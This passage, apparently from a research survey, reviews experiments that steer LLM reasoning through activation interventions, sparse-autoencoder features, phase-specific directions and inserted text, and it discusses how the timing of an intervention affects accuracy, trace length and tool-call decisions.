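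It is easy to start steering at a given fraction of a finished trace, because the trace's length is known. During generation, that point would have to be estimated, which a progress probe could do. The probe should read from a layer before the steered one. Otherwise, steering would directly shift the probe's estimate, which could then show progress the model hasn't made.

### One steered step

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps the amount of steering constant. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer GSM8K questions without an explanation, then tried to make it reason anyway. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that expresses each hidden state as a combination of many features, most of them zero. They chose a feature that was more active when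 the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, raised it by 15 times its average size, and added the resulting change to the hidden state at layer 19 for a single generated token.

Steering one feature at the first token raised accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3% and the average response length from 17 to 83 tokens. When He and colleagues steered a later token instead, the effect dropped sharply after the first token and soon came close to zero. The decline was more gradual when they steered the ten highest-ranked features instead of one. The intervention always covered one token, so the decline can't come from steering fewer tokens.

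This result may still be weak evidence about long reasoning traces. Under these instructions, some responses end after about three tokens, so steering that starts later often begins when the model is partway through its answer or already finished. The first word matters a great deal here. Without steering, the most likely first tokens in the example were numbers and a dollar sign, while steering made "Let" the most likely. The opening word "To" had a similar influence in the experiments by Sinii and colleagues. Once the model has written a number as its answer, steering can no longer change a comparable choice.

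Steering the first token had a much smaller effect when the prompt already asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.1%, and the average length hardly changed, from 234 to 227 tokens. Early steering mainly gets the model to start reasoning, so it adds little when the prompt already does this.

The same method also worked on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the smaller of the two reasoning models that Eisenstadt and colleagues steered. Its GSM8K accuracy under the direct prompt rose from 36.8% to 74.8%, and its average response grew from 66 to 651 tokens. Brief steering at the start can evidently lengthen a response by hundreds of tokens. However, the timing comparison covers only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K.

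### Steering one phase of a solution

The phase-based method described earlier, from much the same group, provides a comparison by relative onset. For each of five phases, He and colleagues trained a direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions to the same question. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one phase at a time. The push depends on how the current state scores:

$$\lambda_t = \min\left\{\lambda_{\max},\ \alpha\,\max\big(\tau_b - s_b(h_t),\ 0\big)\right\}$$

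Here $s_b$ is the score for phase $b$, and $\tau_b$ is a threshold that three quarters of the states from correct solutions exceed. A state that scores above the threshold gets no push.

The published percentages correspond to 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500 and 75 logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong:

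| Steered phase | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 fixed, 4 broken | 11 fixed, 3 broken | 11 fixed, 10 broken |
| 2 | 8 fixed, 3 broken | 6 fixed, 2 broken | 1 fixed, 4 broken |
| 3 | 1 fixed, 0 broken | 2 fixed, 2 broken | 7 fixed, 11 broken |
| 4 | 0 fixed, 0 broken | 1 fixed, 0 broken | 2 fixed, 1 broken |
| 5 | 0 fixed, 0 broken | 0 fixed, 0 broken | 0 fixed, 2 broken |

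On both mathematics sets, steering in the first phase changed the most answers, and steering in the last two changed almost none. On the logic puzzles, the first phase again had the largest effect, but steering broke nearly as many answers as it fixed. The scores separate correct from incorrect solutions better in later phases, where steering has less effect. He and colleagues suggest that early steering has more effect because an early change can affect more of the remaining reasoning.

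A simpler possibility is that the late phases received hardly any steering. On GSM8K, steering phase 4 or 5 changed no answers and left the average length at 234 tokens and its spread at 70. This would happen if most states were already above the threshold or if many solutions skipped those phases. Each phase also has its own direction, so timing and direction vary together. Applying one vector at the same strength in every phase would show how much of the pattern is due to timing. Even steering the early phases barely changed the length of the mathematics solutions, so these results are better evidence about accuracy than about stopping.

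### Text inserted into the reasoning

Researchers can also intervene by writing into the trace. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) introduces *Thinking Intervention*, which adds a sentence to the reasoning when a trigger string appears. If the user asks for an itinerary without commas, the added sentence might be a first-person reminder not to use any. The trigger can be the marker that opens the reasoning, a word such as "wait" in the middle, or the marker that closes it. Insertion at the start worked best, and the paper uses it for its main experiments. On a test of instruction following, it raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points.

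Here too, starting earlier also means a larger dose. After a sentence is inserted at the start, the model can attend to it at every later token, while a sentence inserted at the end can influence only the answer. Inserting the sentence at "wait" complicates the comparison further, because the word can occur many times or never. The result also concerns a reminder of a known requirement, which is useful from the beginning, whereas a sentence saying that the work is nearly done would be false at that point.

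Cheng and colleagues tried text of this second kind at mid-trace proposals. Adding a confident sentence after the proposal raised the share of traces that finished reasoning within 128 tokens by 16 percentage points for Olmo, 27 for Qwen and 44 for Distill, which was more than steering one token achieved. Rewriting the proposal itself in confident words raised the share by only 3 to 15 points. The added sentence is a second proposal in a row, which the researchers say is typical of a trace about to end, so a model may be responding to that pattern as much as to the confident wording.

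### Decisions that precede the reasoning

Steering that starts later would also miss anything the model settles before it starts to reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. The probes used the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. On two benchmarks, they ranked a case that ended in a tool call above one that didn't more than 90% of the time. They did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were almost perfect by its end.

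A probe's early success doesn't prove that the model has made a decision. The prompt lists the available tools, and the right action depends largely on whether one of them fits the request. A probe could detect that fit without detecting a decision. The correctness probes that He and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore steered along the difference between the average states that preceded a tool call and those that didn't. At the highest strength, this made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it originally hadn't on one benchmark, and in 53 of 100 on the other. Steering the opposite way prevented 49 and 26 of 100 calls, respectively. Steering with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. With the tool-call vector, the reasoning usually became longer and often gave reasons for the new action. For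 example, when a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the steered model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 instead of explaining that it couldn't play music, as it had without steering.

The researchers took the vector from the model's state before it began reasoning, but they added it while the model processed the prompt and at every token it wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect depends on steering at that early point. Steering also had a larger effect on Qwen3-4B when it reasoned first (62 added calls on the first benchmark) than when it answered immediately (29). That could be another effect of dose, because a model that reasons writes many more tokens with the vector added. Comparing runs that add the vector only before the first reasoning token with runs that add it only at a later token would test whether timing matters.

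### Where an early push helps and where it harms

Whether early steering improves the answer depends on what it adds or removes. Triggering reasoning at the first token helps on GSM8K because the model would otherwise guess. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the same intervention lowered accuracy from 30.8% to 21.7% for Gemma-3-4B and from 32.8% to 27.7% for Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit on GPQA to questions that depend less on multi-step reasoning. A token limit may explain part of it, because starting to reason early doesn't help if the model is cut off before it finishes. With a prompt that asks for reasoning, Qwen3-4B's responses to these questions averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that nearly all of them hit a limit. With the same kind of prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote 3,742 tokens on average,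 and its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 41.4%.

Confidence is riskier to add early, because the model has no answer yet to be confident about. At a strength of 0.1, steering from answer proposals barely changed accuracy, while steering from the first token lowered Olmo's accuracy by 2.3 points. The two experiments used different samples of traces, and half of the proposals in the first experiment were final ones, where little could go wrong. Still, the difference fits Cheng and colleagues' explanation.

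A push towards "nearly finished" probably carries a similar risk. Before the model first proposes an answer, the push can shorten the trace only by cutting work on the problem. Afterwards, it would mostly cut repeated checks, which never produced a different answer in more than four fifths of the traces. Starting at the first proposal therefore looks better than starting at any fixed token count or fraction of the trace, though the model would still miss some corrections to wrong answers. A good test would be to delay steering until the first proposal in Eisenstadt and colleagues' combination of steering and a concise prompt, which failed on at least 16 problems that the prompt alone had solved. If the delay eliminated those failures, then steering before the first proposal caused them.
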